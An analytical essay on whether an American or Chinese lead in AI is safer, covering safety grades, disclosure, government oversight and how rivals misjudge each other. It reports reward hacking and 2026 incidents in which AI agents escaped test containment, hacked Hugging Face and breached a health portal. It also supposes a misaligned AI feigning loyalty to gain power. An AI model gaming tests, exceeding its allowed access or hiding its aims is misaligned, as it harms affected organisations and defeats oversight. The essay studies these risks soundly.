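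Jackson Wagner, replying to Tomás B. in 2025, asked where to find China's equivalents of the British and American government institutes that test AI. He also asked whether any Chinese laboratory had published a safety plan as detailed as OpenAI's or Anthropic's, or had seen staff resign in protest. He suspected that much of what China calls AI safety research is about stopping models from making things up or saying something politically incorrect. Another commenter cited a 2024 report by Concordia AI, a Chinese safety research organization, as evidence that discussion of AI safety in China sometimes covers human extinction.

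In February 2025, China launched a self-described counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Chinese institutions also published more papers on the safety of the most advanced AI, going from 11 to 26 a month within a year, according to Concordia's 2025 report, as summarized in ZDNet Korea's *말로만 끝내지 않는 中…AI 안전 논문 폭증에 연구그룹 '3배' 늘었다*. Some of the new papers dealt with aligning superhuman systems and detecting deception. Companies lagged behind the researchers. Seventeen of them signed a safety pledge in December 2024, but only three of the 13 leading developers had published specific safety results, and none had published any on loss of control.

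The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the best source for comparing developers across countries. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence from before June 3, 2026. The index's "existential safety" category covers a company's strategy and research for keeping very advanced AI under control.

| Company | Country | Overall grade | Score | Risk assessment | Existential safety |
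|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | US | C | 2.28 | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | US | C | 2.01 | C+ | D |
| Meta | US | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | China | D− | 0.88 | F | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | D− | 0.87 | F | F |
| xAI | US | F | 0.65 | D− | F |
| DeepSeek | China | F | 0.47 | F | F |
| Mistral | France | F | 0.33 | F | F |

The five American companies' grades average 1.78, and the three Chinese companies' grades average 0.74. But the difference between Anthropic and xAI is about twice the difference between those averages. By these grades, an American lead is a good sign for safety mainly if Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind holds it.

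The grades are a rough guide to the risk of misalignment. Some indicators, such as watermarking and military use, have little to do with it. Companies also get credit for publishing information, and Alibaba and DeepSeek didn't answer the index's survey, nor did xAI or Mistral. Still, none of the three Chinese companies has published a safety framework, a document that commits a developer to particular precautions as its models become more dangerous. They appear to leave the matter to the government, and the reviewers described this strategy for highly advanced AI as "complete passivity".

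According to a count by the research firm SemiAnalysis, reported in The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*, nine leading Chinese companies released 857 models between 2021 and mid-September 2026. Only 31 had a published safety result for that specific model, and only nine of those results were available by launch. No major Chinese developer had released a leading text model with public tests for all of cyber, biological and loss-of-control dangers.

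The 3.6% figure exaggerates the problem, though. As Arab 48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026) explains, the researchers didn't apply a main model's results to its other sizes and versions. A company that tested its best model thoroughly and released nine smaller versions without separate results would score 10%. SemiAnalysis also warned that a model without published results may still have been tested, and it gave no comparable figure for American companies.

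Tests of the models themselves avoid this difficulty. The safety company Gray Swan measures how often AIs engage in "reward hacking", which means exploiting a loophole to earn a high score without doing the task. In 2016, for example, an AI playing a boat-racing game kept circling in a lagoon and hitting the same three targets because this earned more points than finishing the race. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports a rate of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 4.1% for two Anthropic models. Models from the Chinese companies Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst, but so were models from the American company Nvidia. The rate was 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash and 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7.

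These results come from only 25 scenarios, and a low rate could mean that a model has learned which loopholes testers look for. But they measure something close to misalignment, which most published complaints about Chinese models don't. Britain's AI Security Institute found that people could get past DeepSeek's cybersecurity safeguards just by asking again, according to AI Under Heaven, a newsletter about Chinese AI. In Lingua Sinica's *Can China Be Trusted to Lead on AI Safety?*, testers describe getting instructions for making poisons and explosives from DeepSeek and Alibaba models with a trick that OpenAI blocked long ago. Concordia's newsletter, AI Safety in China, reported that a Chinese state-affiliated think tank found that most of the coding models it tested lacked adequate safeguards against use in cyberattacks.

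Weak safeguards against misuse are only indirect evidence about alignment. A model that helps a criminal is doing what its user wants, and it can be dangerous without having any aims of its own. But weak safeguards suggest that the company spends little on safety in general.

There is little evidence so far that Chinese censorship makes models deceptive, though some people expect it to because it rewards models for hiding what they know. A Chinese model that won't discuss the Tiananmen Square protests behaves much like an American model that won't explain how to cook methamphetamine. Developers trained both models to withhold information, and it isn't obvious that either kind of training teaches a model to deceive its own developers.

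### The incidents of 2026

The companies with the best grades had the most alarming accidents. Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls* reports that in July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of containment during internal evaluations and hacked into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI identified reward hacking as a main cause. In September, Australia said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health portal, according to The Indian Express. Anthropic also disclosed security incidents involving its agents.

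Both alignment and containment failed in these incidents, at companies that employ some of the most experienced safety researchers. None of the incidents was an attempt to take over the world.

Chinese developers have admitted to milder incidents. In *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity*, Colville reviewed their technical papers and found agents that exploited network access their test environments already allowed, and some that crashed internal systems. None of the papers described an agent that broke out of a properly secured environment or harmed an outside organization. The absence of such reports could mean that Chinese developers are more careful, that their models are less capable, or that they don't publish their worst accidents. The gradings make the first explanation hard to believe. Chinese developers do at least recognize the underlying problem. In a June paper, Alibaba's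 Qwen team called reward hacking "an inevitable consequence of sustained optimisation towards an imperfect objective".

A careful company with a very powerful model can therefore pose a greater danger than a careless one with a weaker model. The grades would better indicate which company is more likely to lose control of a superintelligence if every company's models were equally capable.

Four American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, have also weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached dangerous limits. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute said this had undermined safety frameworks "across the board". Anthropic changed its pledge in February 2026, and Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even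 as capabilities grow* (2026), the voluntary system has started to erode before governments have built a durable replacement.

But OpenAI and Anthropic did pause some training after the incidents. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) says the company paused part of its training for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold until August 28. Anthropic announced in August that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. After another incident in September, OpenAI paused training of its latest models and said it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards, according to the Associated Press. OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra.

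So American companies can stop without waiting for anyone else, at least for a few weeks after an embarrassing accident. That may be long enough to repair a faulty test environment, but it is unlikely to be long enough to work out why a system has the wrong goals.

### Months in hand

A developer that finds deceptive behavior in its new model needs time to investigate. It can spend six months on the problem and still be ahead if its nearest competitor is a year behind. But with a lead of only two weeks, even a developer that takes the danger seriously may cut the investigation short because it expects a less careful competitor to overtake it.

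In 2026, American AI developers seemed to be somewhat less than a year ahead of their Chinese rivals. That spring, Anthropic began telling US officials about Mythos, a model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* cites a co-founder of Zhipu (Z.ai), who promised a Chinese equivalent before the end of the year, and an American think tank that expected one in February 2027.

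America's lead over China in AI can be much longer than the time any one American company has for alignment work, because American companies also compete with each other. Suppose Anthropic is ten months ahead of the best Chinese laboratory but only two months ahead of OpenAI. Anthropic can pause for two months before it loses its own lead. It can use the other eight months for safety only if OpenAI pauses too, perhaps because the government requires it.

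A Chinese lead would probably be short, because China is behind and lacks chips. DeepSeek's head, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that he needed 200,000 of Huawei's newest chips to train a leading model and could get only 16,000. He expected the shortage to last at least three years. If a Chinese company took the lead in that time, American companies with far more computing power would be right behind it, so it would have very little time for safety. An American company that won as narrowly would have just as little. As a participant in *Why is it worse for x risk for China to win* noticed, a Chinese win would probably be narrow, so it is easy to blame China for a danger that comes from the race being close.

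A developer eight months behind the leader can learn from the leader's accidents if the leader reports them. Chinese laboratories could read about the Hugging Face incident and check their own test environments before their models were capable of the same thing. If China led and kept its accidents secret, American developers would have to discover each failure for themselves.

### Which government would stop a dangerous project

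Remarks by Victor Shih, a specialist in Chinese politics, on Patel's podcast suggest a reason to expect more caution from China. The Chinese Communist Party tries to prevent any organization it doesn't control from becoming powerful. It might see a data center full of expert minds as something close to a foreign invasion, and might place officials in companies and government agencies to watch for an AI it couldn't command. On this view, people who think the party is obsessed with power have more reason to trust it to stop a rogue AI.

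China has some record of slowing its companies down. In 2023, it held up new models for three to six months while regulators wrote rules for generative AI and worked through the first approvals, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment told ChinaTalk. The process now burdens companies with heavy testing and paperwork but is not a ban. Sheehan thinks it has equipped China to respond to AI-enabled cyberattacks about as smoothly as any country could.

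Other Chinese agencies have reacted quickly to new dangers. When the AI agent OpenClaw became popular in early 2026, the national cybersecurity response team and the Ministry of State Security published warnings about it. AI Safety in China reports that the ministry's guidance got more than a million views on one social network. China's main AI standards body has also set up a safety working group.

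China's AI oversight wouldn't necessarily test for misalignment. Sheehan says that companies spend the overwhelming majority of their testing time on political and social content. In September, Chen Yixin, the head of the Ministry of State Security, published a list of six main AI risks. He put the security of the regime first, warning that hostile forces might use foreign models to spread harmful messages. According to Vesti.bg's *Двойният страх на Китай от изкуствения интелект*, the others included attacks on infrastructure, spying, export restrictions and modern warfare. He doesn't seem to have had in mind a Chinese model escaping its own developers' control. The state-affiliated think tank that tested coding models acknowledged the risk of losing control, but ranked it a medium-to-low priority because it thought this was unlikely to happen soon.

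Official attention to the problem has increased, however. China's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, published in September 2026, covers models that deceive their evaluators, escape from test environments or improve themselves. It recommends that developers check safety during training, but it is only guidance, as the analyst Poe Zhao explains in The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*. The binding rules apply when a company offers an AI service to the public. Regulators can then inspect the training data and algorithms, but no independent evaluator has a continuing right to monitor a model during training.

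The United States has fewer mechanisms for regulating AI and, until 2026, showed less interest in doing so. In ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, former White House official Julian Gewirtz recalls that senior Trump administration officials mocked the idea of AI safety. They changed their minds because of Anthropic's Mythos model. When Anthropic released a related model, Fable 5, in June, the Commerce Department ordered it suspended within days, citing national security. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the government also got OpenAI to limit the first preview of GPT-5.6 to trusted partners. Two members of Congress have proposed a law that would let the government suspend the development of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

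This record undermines the view that the American government can't or won't act against its own companies. It also weakens the argument from the party's love of control, since Washington doesn't share that obsession and still intervened once it was frightened. But it was frightened of cyberattacks, and the head of the government's AI testing center resigned after three months, so its attention to AI that escapes control could be brief.

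Both governments have mostly used their power at release, but a misaligned AI might act before then. OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face during an internal evaluation, so a government that inspected only finished products would have inspected them too late. Dario Amodei has proposed placing independent evaluators with access to training inside laboratories. The blogger thezvi reports in *AI #197* that OpenAI now allows at least some form of this. No American law requires it. If the party placed its own officials in Chinese laboratories, they would have similar access but would also answer to leaders who wanted the project to succeed.

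The party's control would be least useful once a model has been released. Chinese companies often publish their models' weights, the numbers needed to run a copy, and Xi has endorsed this openness. No government can recall a model that thousands of people abroad have downloaded. The companies might stop publishing their most dangerous models. Kendra Schaefer, a guest on the Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*, thinks a major security incident could change Beijing's mind about open weights.

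Relying on the party's fear of rivals has a more basic problem. That fear would make officials alert to an AI that disobeyed, but a misaligned AI clever enough to take over would have reason to seem loyal. A party that wants machines to monitor its citizens and command its soldiers might welcome such a system and give it more power.

### Whether bad news would reach the people in charge

A leader willing to shut down a dangerous project can do so only if someone reports the danger, and officials in an authoritarian system have good reason not to. An official posted to an AI company with orders to help China win would be unpopular if he announced that its best model had tried to deceive him. He might ignore the problem, or accept a superficial fix and report that everything was fine. Before the Chernobyl disaster, Soviet officials knew of dangerous flaws in the reactor's design and didn't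 tell the people who operated it.

An employee at a Chinese laboratory who was worried about safety would have to raise it through the party and hope that someone there wanted to know, while an American could also go to a newspaper or a member of Congress. Erich Grunewald's argument about opacity and missing checks, made in reply to Tomás B., is strongest here because it applies even if China's top leaders sincerely want to prevent an AI takeover. A participant in *Why is it worse for x risk for China to win* added that if the party line was to pursue AI aggressively, nobody should count on a Chinese Yudkowsky or on whistleblowers in Chinese laboratories.

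The evidence from 2026 mostly supports Grunewald. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed their incidents publicly, although no general federal law required it. China's rules require companies to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities but not to the public. According to Colville, Z.ai published a list of software flaws that its model had found, then took it down and said it would send future findings to state databases. Schaefer expects that China would withhold information after a major AI incident, as it did with COVID-19.

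None of the three Chinese companies in the Future of Life Institute's index has a public whistleblowing policy. The index also criticizes Meta, an American company, for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and for suppressing dissent in other ways.

Secrecy towards foreigners doesn't mean that China's own leaders are uninformed, though. The rule that companies must report incidents to the authorities could leave Beijing better informed than Washington, if companies obey it. The people able to stop a Chinese project might then learn a good deal from an accident, even though the rest of the world would learn nothing. Foreigners may also become slightly more likely to hear about accidents. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the two countries agreed in September to set up a channel for AI incidents. Nobody yet knows what either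 government would be willing to share through it.

Shih's remarks give a reason to think that a Chinese leader who heard of a dangerous model would stop it, and Grunewald's give a reason to think that the news would not reach that leader. Both can be right, and China and the United States can still be equally likely to stop a dangerous project. Let *v* be the chance that the news reaches somebody who can stop the project, and *h* the chance that this person then does so. The project stops with probability *vh*. If a Chinese leader would very likely act but would probably never hear, *h* might be 0.8 and *v* only 0.3. If an American president would probably hear but would hesitate to hurt a leading company, *h* might be 0.4 and *v* 0.6. The probability of stopping the project would then be 0.24 in both countries.

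### Nationality or a close race

The remaining question is how much of the danger would follow from China's being the leader, and how much from the leader's being in a hurry. Suppose that without extra safety work, and if nobody stops the project, the leader's first superintelligence has a chance *D* of taking over. Suppose each year of extra work halves this chance. After *t* months of work, the risk of an AI takeover is

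*D* × 2^(−*t*/12) × (1 − *vh*).

Suppose *D* is 0.5 for an American leader and 0.6 for a Chinese one, to reflect the difference in effort and skill, and *vh* is 0.24 for both. These numbers are invented.

| Leader | Six months for extra safety work | No time for extra safety work |
|---|---|---|
| American | 27% | 38% |
| Chinese | 32% | 46% |

The estimated risk of misalignment rises by 19 percentage points, from 27% if an American developer leads with six months to spare to 46% if a Chinese developer leads with none. More than half of that increase would occur even if the United States won the close race. The rest depends on the assumption that Chinese developers are somewhat worse at alignment.

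That assumption is reasonable for now, but it is more about particular companies than about China. Replacing Anthropic with xAI as the American leader could raise *D* by more than replacing an average American company with an average Chinese one. Companies' safety efforts can also change quickly. *AI Safety in China* mentions a new safety department at ByteDance and a staged release of Z.ai's GLM-5.3. Neither is strong evidence, but China's output of safety papers more than doubled in a year, so it might not stay behind for long.

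Nationality matters much less to the value of extra time. A few months of delay would help a Chinese engineer as much as an American one, provided that the company uses them for safety. China's chip shortage makes a Chinese company less likely to have a lead and would shorten any lead it had, but it also lengthens an American company's lead.

Whether the state would step in depends on nationality more than the other two causes do, and it is the hardest to judge. If news travelled as well in China as in the United States, with *v* at 0.6 and *h* still at 0.8, the Chinese leader's risk with no time to spare would fall from 46% to 31%, below the American leader's 38% despite China's weaker developers. If *v* was only 0.1, the risk would be 55%. The evidence from 2026 makes the low value of *v* more plausible than the high one, but it comes mostly from what China tells foreigners, whereas the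 risk depends on what its leaders hear.

One participant in the 2025 thread pointed out a further reason for American safety advocates to prefer an American lead. They can talk to the people who run American laboratories but have almost no influence over Chinese ones. This is a real advantage, but a Chinese researcher with the same worries could make the same argument for a Chinese lead.

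## Misjudging a rival's intentions

How rushed American developers feel depends partly on what they think China is trying to do. If they believe Beijing will build superintelligence as fast as it can, a lead of ten months looks short. But if China's leaders mainly want more productive factories and tighter control at home, the developers have more time than they think.

Two mistakes are common in judging a rival. "Mirror-imaging" means filling gaps in one's knowledge by assuming that the other side thinks like one's own. "Threat inflation" means claiming more danger than the evidence supports, whether out of real fear or for gain. Threat inflation always exaggerates the danger, but mirror-imaging can also understate it. An official who regards a weapon as useless may miss a threat by assuming that nobody else is building it. A Californian engineer who considers superintelligence the greatest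 prize in history may exaggerate a threat by assuming that Xi Jinping does too.

### How governments misread each other

*Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Heuer, 1999) collects articles Heuer wrote for CIA analysts. In one of its examples of mirror-imaging, US intelligence agencies had evidence in 1977 of what looked like a nuclear test site in South Africa. Many analysts dismissed it because South Africa had no enemy it could usefully bomb, but the country went on to build six nuclear weapons. India tested a bomb in 1998, although most analysts had expected the threat of sanctions to stop it and had treated its new government's promises of nuclear weapons as campaign talk.

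People also tend to explain their own actions by their circumstances and other people's by their character, which makes rivals look more hostile than they are. When the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in 1979, Americans tended to attribute the invasion to the regime's expansionism. Heuer suggests that Soviet leaders probably saw themselves as responding to a threat on their border, though he inferred this from psychology, not from evidence about the Kremlin.

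He also draws on the political scientist Robert Jervis, who argued in 1976 that people tend to see plans in a foreign government's actions and are slow to recognize accident and confusion. A divided government that contradicts itself therefore looks devious. China's chip policy may be an example. The head of DeepSeek complains that he can't get enough chips, while his government turns away chips that an American company would like to sell. These facts are hard to fit into a single plan for building superintelligence.

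Jervis is also one of the main theorists of the "security dilemma". A country takes steps to protect itself, its neighbor can't tell whether the steps are defensive, and the neighbor responds in kind, which leaves both less safe. Neither has to want a fight. Suppose each of two countries values the outcome at 10 if both hold back from an AI race, 8 if it races alone, 4 if both race and 0 if only the other one races. If *p* is the chance that the rival holds back, holding back is worth 10*p* and racing is worth

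8*p* + 4(1 − *p*) = 4 + 4*p*.

Holding back is better only if *p*, the probability that the rival also holds back, is more than 2/3. So a country that prefers mutual restraint to any other outcome will still race if it thinks there is more than a one in three chance that its rival will. Two such countries can end up racing each other, and each will take the other's behavior as proof that its suspicion was right.

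A rival that would rather win than have both sides hold back will race no matter what others do. Jervis pointed out that such an aggressive rival calls for the opposite treatment from a frightened one, because restraint may encourage it, whereas threats make a frightened country more dangerous.

Collecting more information doesn't necessarily settle which kind of rival a country faces. Heuer describes an experiment in which eight experienced racing tipsters predicted the results of 40 horse races, first with five facts about each horse, then with 10, 20 and 40. Their average accuracy stayed the same, but they became steadily more confident.

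### Three weapons programs

In August 1939, eight months after chemists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission, Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had seized. The United States went on to spend about $2 billion on the Manhattan Project, and many of its scientists believed they were racing Hitler. But in 1942 the German army had concluded that a bomb wouldn't be ready in time to affect the war, and German physicists never achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction. American investigators learned this in November 1944 from papers they found in Strasbourg.

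The fear of a German bomb was reasonable in 1939, when underestimating Germany could have been disastrous. It was partly mirror-imaging, since physicists who saw that a bomb was possible assumed that equally able Germans would be building one. Joseph Rotblat resigned from the Manhattan Project when he heard that there was no German bomb, but nearly everyone else carried on, and the United States used the weapon against Japan three months after Germany surrendered.

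The "missile gap" was a more straightforward case of threat inflation. After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in October 1957, American intelligence estimated that the Soviets could have 500 intercontinental missiles by the early 1960s. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the idea by boasting of a factory that turned out 250 rockets a year. The US Air Force, which wanted more missiles, gave some of the highest estimates, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on the gap in 1960. By September 1961, spy satellites had helped bring the official estimate down to between 10 and 25 launchers, though the true number was probably about four.

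The United States deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles anyway. Khrushchev, who was far behind, put shorter-range missiles in Cuba in 1962, and by about 1970 the Soviet Union had more intercontinental missiles than the United States. The mistaken American belief in a missile gap therefore probably helped cause the Soviet buildup.

Western governments underestimated the Soviet biological weapons program. President Nixon ended the American program in 1969, partly because his advisers saw little military use for it. In 1972, the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning such weapons, and within about a year it had set up Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organization that secretly developed them. Tens of thousands of people eventually worked in the Soviet program. In April 1979, anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and some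 respected Western scientists found this plausible. American officials suspected the truth but didn't know how large the program was until a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989.

People who had given up biological weapons as useless found it hard to believe that anyone else would want so many. Soviet scientists also made the error of mirror-imaging, or expecting a rival to think as they did. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, said he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too.

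Three famous cases can't show how often governments overestimate their rivals, but they do suggest that it matters whether outsiders can count what they fear. Satellites could photograph missile launchers, but a laboratory making vaccines looks much like one making weapons. AI is somewhere in between. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that nobody can count AI the way they count planes or missiles. A large data center is easy to see from above, but a photograph won't show whether it is training a superintelligence or running a shopping site.

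### Whether China is racing

In *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* (The Wire China, 2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke argue that most of China's influential policy advisers don't expect AGI soon. These advisers consider present methods a promising step towards it but probably not enough. The government's priorities are to spread AI through the economy and to become less dependent on low-cost exports. On this account, the race to AGI is between American companies. Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who studies AI risk, has elsewhere called the idea that China is seeking lasting dominance through superintelligence a fiction constructed almost entirely by people connected with the United States.

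China's official plans mostly support him. The 2017 plan that first alarmed Washington aimed to make China a world leader in AI by 2030. The AI+ Initiative of August 2025 is the fullest statement of current strategy and doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. Its targets are for AI agents and smart devices to reach more than 70% of their potential users by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. The Five-Year Plan published in March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths" for general AI. The Chinese term for this also means "general-purpose AI", which sounds much less momentous.

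Xi's speeches have a similar emphasis. In April 2025 he told the Politburo, the party's top leadership, to seek self-reliance in AI and concentrate on applications. Three months later, Premier Li Qiang announced an action plan that called for international solidarity in keeping AI safe and controllable. Xi talked about shared prosperity when he launched China's new AI cooperation organization in July 2026.

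The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said that they want to build AGI, and in September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, described superintelligence as the eventual goal. A government's silence is weak evidence of its intentions, since the Soviet Union kept Biopreparat, its biological weapons programme, secret. Boasts are no more reliable, as Khrushchev exaggerated the Soviet Union's missile strength.

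Spending is harder to fake. Private investors put about $286 billion into AI in the United States in 2025 and about $12 billion in China. Even if the Chinese government added $56 billion, one of the higher estimates, China's total would be less than a quarter of American private investment. These totals cover every kind of AI, so they don't show how much either country spends on the most advanced models. *Transformer* adds that Beijing has made no concerted effort to pool the country's computing power, as a state project to build AGI would require.

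There are some signs of greater urgency. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) cites the state-owned Bank of China's announcement of 1 trillion yuan (about $140 billion) in investment, and a Reuters report that China had told its AI leaders to avoid traveling to the United States. But a bank's promise to finance an industry over several years is very different from a Manhattan Project, and a government might keep its scientists at home to protect its secrets or because it feared that the Americans would arrest them.

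Low spending could also reflect China's chip shortage. In a debate reported by IT Brief New Zealand, a supporter of export controls quoted DeepSeek's chief executive as saying money had never been the company's problem. If the shortage explains the low spending, China might race as soon as it had enough chips.

China's treatment of Nvidia is more informative because the government had a choice. The United States has allowed Nvidia to sell H200 chips to China under certain conditions, but by mid-2026 China was still refusing them. A government that expected superintelligence within two years and wanted to build it first would probably have bought every chip it could. The University of Technology Sydney (2025) described an earlier dispute with Nvidia as part of a shift from dependence on foreign technology to domestic control. That fits a country that cares more about industry than about AGI,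 but it also fits one that expects a long race and wants to have its own chips by the final stage.

Chinese courts have also ruled in favor of workers whose employers replaced them with AI, and the government has publicized the rulings. This makes AI less profitable for the companies that buy it, so it would be a strange policy for a country desperate to develop AI quickly.

The evidence up to 2026 therefore fits industrial use, self-sufficiency and domestic control much better than a state-led sprint to superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues and *Against racing to AGI* (2025) agree that China doesn't yet seem determined to race. These judgments are less independent than they look, because two of Rendall's group also wrote *Against racing to AGI*, the group quotes Ó hÉigeartaigh, and he co-wrote the research behind *Transformer*'s article. They also describe the present, and China's leaders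 could change their minds within months if a model frightened or impressed them enough, much as Anthropic's Mythos changed minds in Washington.

### Past restraint and future power

A government that isn't racing to superintelligence might still want to dominate the world, and might use superintelligence to do so if it got the chance. The 2026 essay *China Derangement Syndrome* separates three fears that American politicians and executives tend to treat as one: that China might overthrow Western governments, that it might win a new cold war by becoming so rich and admired that other countries copied it, and that it might make itself too strong for the United States to overthrow. The essay calls the first fear unfounded and suggests that some people who express it are really worried about the third.

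The essay cites China's record abroad as evidence. China has one overseas military base, in Djibouti, while the United States has more than 700. It spends 1.7% of its GDP on its armed forces, half the American share. It has promised never to use nuclear weapons first, and has settled most of its land borders by compromise, often accepting the smaller part of the disputed territory. The essay also claims that China has never attacked a country it doesn't border.

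Commenters found exceptions, including a fifteenth-century Chinese fleet that fought in Sri Lanka. One objected that a country could conquer much of the world by attacking only its neighbors, one after another. Several mentioned Taiwan. Beijing regards the island as part of China, so an invasion wouldn't necessarily mean that it also intended to attack a country like France. But the effects would reach far beyond Asia, because Taiwan makes so many of the world's advanced chips.

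Wei Dai raised a more serious objection, comparing China to an AI that behaves well while it is weak. China hasn't had the means to fight wars across an ocean. Since 1949 it has fought the United States and its allies in Korea, as well as India, the Soviet Union and Vietnam, all on or near its own borders. A clever government with large ambitions would wait, as in the saying often attributed to Deng Xiaoping, "hide your strength, bide your time."

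Some arithmetic shows how little past restraint can prove. Take someone who starts out thinking there is a 30% chance that China would seek to dominate the world if it could. Suppose a weak country with that ambition would leave distant countries alone 90% of the time, and a country without it would do so 99% of the time. Seeing restraint should then lower the estimate only to

0.3 × 0.9 / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.99) ≈ 28%.

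If China already had overwhelming power, an ambitious government might hold back only 20% of the time, so seeing China hold back would lower the estimated probability that its government is ambitious to about 8%. But by the time anyone could observe this, it would be too late to act on it.

The essay partly accepts this. In 1895, a European could have said that the United States had hardly any army and kept to its own continent, yet within a few years it had seized several Spanish colonies. But this argument applies to powerful countries in general, so it gives everyone else as much reason to fear an all-powerful United States as it gives Americans to fear an all-powerful China.

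### How Washington looks from Beijing

Chinese analysts have their own evidence of hostile American intentions. Global Times' *What is behind the rise of ‘China AI threat’ narrative* compares today's chip controls to the Cold War embargo that kept advanced technology from communist countries. It describes American alarm about Chinese AI as a hysterical reaction to China's progress. Global Times is state-run and has an interest in making the controls look unreasonable, but a Chinese official could easily believe its account.

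Such an official could also read a 2024 essay by Dario Amodei, the head of the American company Anthropic. It describes a strategy in which democracies would build powerful AI quickly and deny their rivals the chips to do the same. They would then offer authoritarian countries a share of the benefits in exchange for becoming democratic, and countries that refused would face superior military power. Americans may see this as a way to defend freedom, but to the Chinese Communist Party it is a plan to end its rule.

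Amodei doesn't run American policy. A Chinese analyst who treated his essay as a statement of official aims would be making one of the errors Heuer describes, drawing large conclusions from people who speak only for themselves. The Trump administration has repeatedly loosened chip controls, which Rendall and colleagues take as a sign that Washington hasn't consistently been racing either. Beijing could see the loosening as a trick to keep China dependent on American chips. Chinese officials may have been acting on that fear in 2025, when they summoned Nvidia over suspected hidden controls in its products. Nvidia denied that there were any.

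American statements can also weaken the people in China who most want caution. Samm Sacks, an American researcher, was in Shanghai for a conference when the US government published its AI Action Plan in July 2025. A Chinese participant at one meeting said that the plan's opening line, about a race for "global dominance", made it very hard to argue for safety rules in China. This is an example of the security dilemma, and *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races* warns that American racing could create the race it is supposed to win. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* expects the effect to build on itself, with a cornered China looking for leverage elsewhere, possibly over Taiwan.

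### Who gains from each story

Many people benefit when Americans fear China. *Transformer* reports that in 2017 Sam Altman told US intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government funding to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. Scale AI, whose head warned Congress about Chinese military AI, won a $249 million defense contract in 2022. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote an influential essay in 2024 urging the United States to win the AI race, then started an investment fund that now manages more than $1.5 billion, much of it in chips, energy and data centers.

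People also use the same fear to argue against regulation. Opponents of a California bill that would have required safety tests warned that it would "let China take the lead on AI". The AI Now Institute finds similar arguments in debates about monopolies and data privacy.

Other people gain when the threat looks small. Nvidia wants to sell chips in China, and the Chinese government wants the remaining export controls lifted. Campaigners for an international slowdown have an easier case if China isn't racing, which may affect how they describe Chinese intentions. But funding doesn't always determine opinion. *Transformer*'s main funder, Coefficient Giving, also supported some of the think tanks that shaped the Biden administration's controls, and *Transformer* still published an attack on the reasoning behind them.

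A motive to exaggerate doesn't make a claim false. But the Air Force wanted missiles whether or not there was a gap, and would have said much the same in either case, so its estimates were poor evidence. American AI companies' warnings about China are poor evidence for the same reason. People have even used the race to justify opposite policies. Biden's officials restricted chip sales to win it, while David Sacks, as Trump's AI adviser, defended selling chips to China by arguing that winning means having the world run on American technology.

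### Signs that would tell a racing rival from a cautious one

Heuer advises looking for evidence that is likely under one explanation and unlikely under the other. A speech about safety fails this test because a government racing to develop AI would also give one. The following signs are better evidence because a government could fake them only by giving up something it wanted.

| What to watch | More likely if China is racing | More likely if China is cautious |
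|---|---|---|
| Computing power | The state pools the chips of several companies for one project | Chips stay spread across many companies and industries |
| Foreign chips | China buys every advanced chip it can | China turns chips away even when this slows its best models |
| Failed safety tests | A leading model goes into use anyway | Regulators hold it back for months |
| An American pause | Chinese companies rush to catch up | Chinese companies carry on as before or slow down too |

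The table omits some obvious signs because they are ambiguous. If Chinese companies stopped publishing their models' weights, they might be hiding their progress or keeping a dangerous model away from criminals. A new data center could serve almost any purpose.

It would be especially useful to know how China would respond to an American pause, and the pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic in August and September 2026 offered a small chance to find out. But they lasted only weeks, and Chinese companies short of chips couldn't have sped up much in that time even if they had wanted to. A longer pause would be a better test, but it would also be more dangerous if China turned out to be racing.

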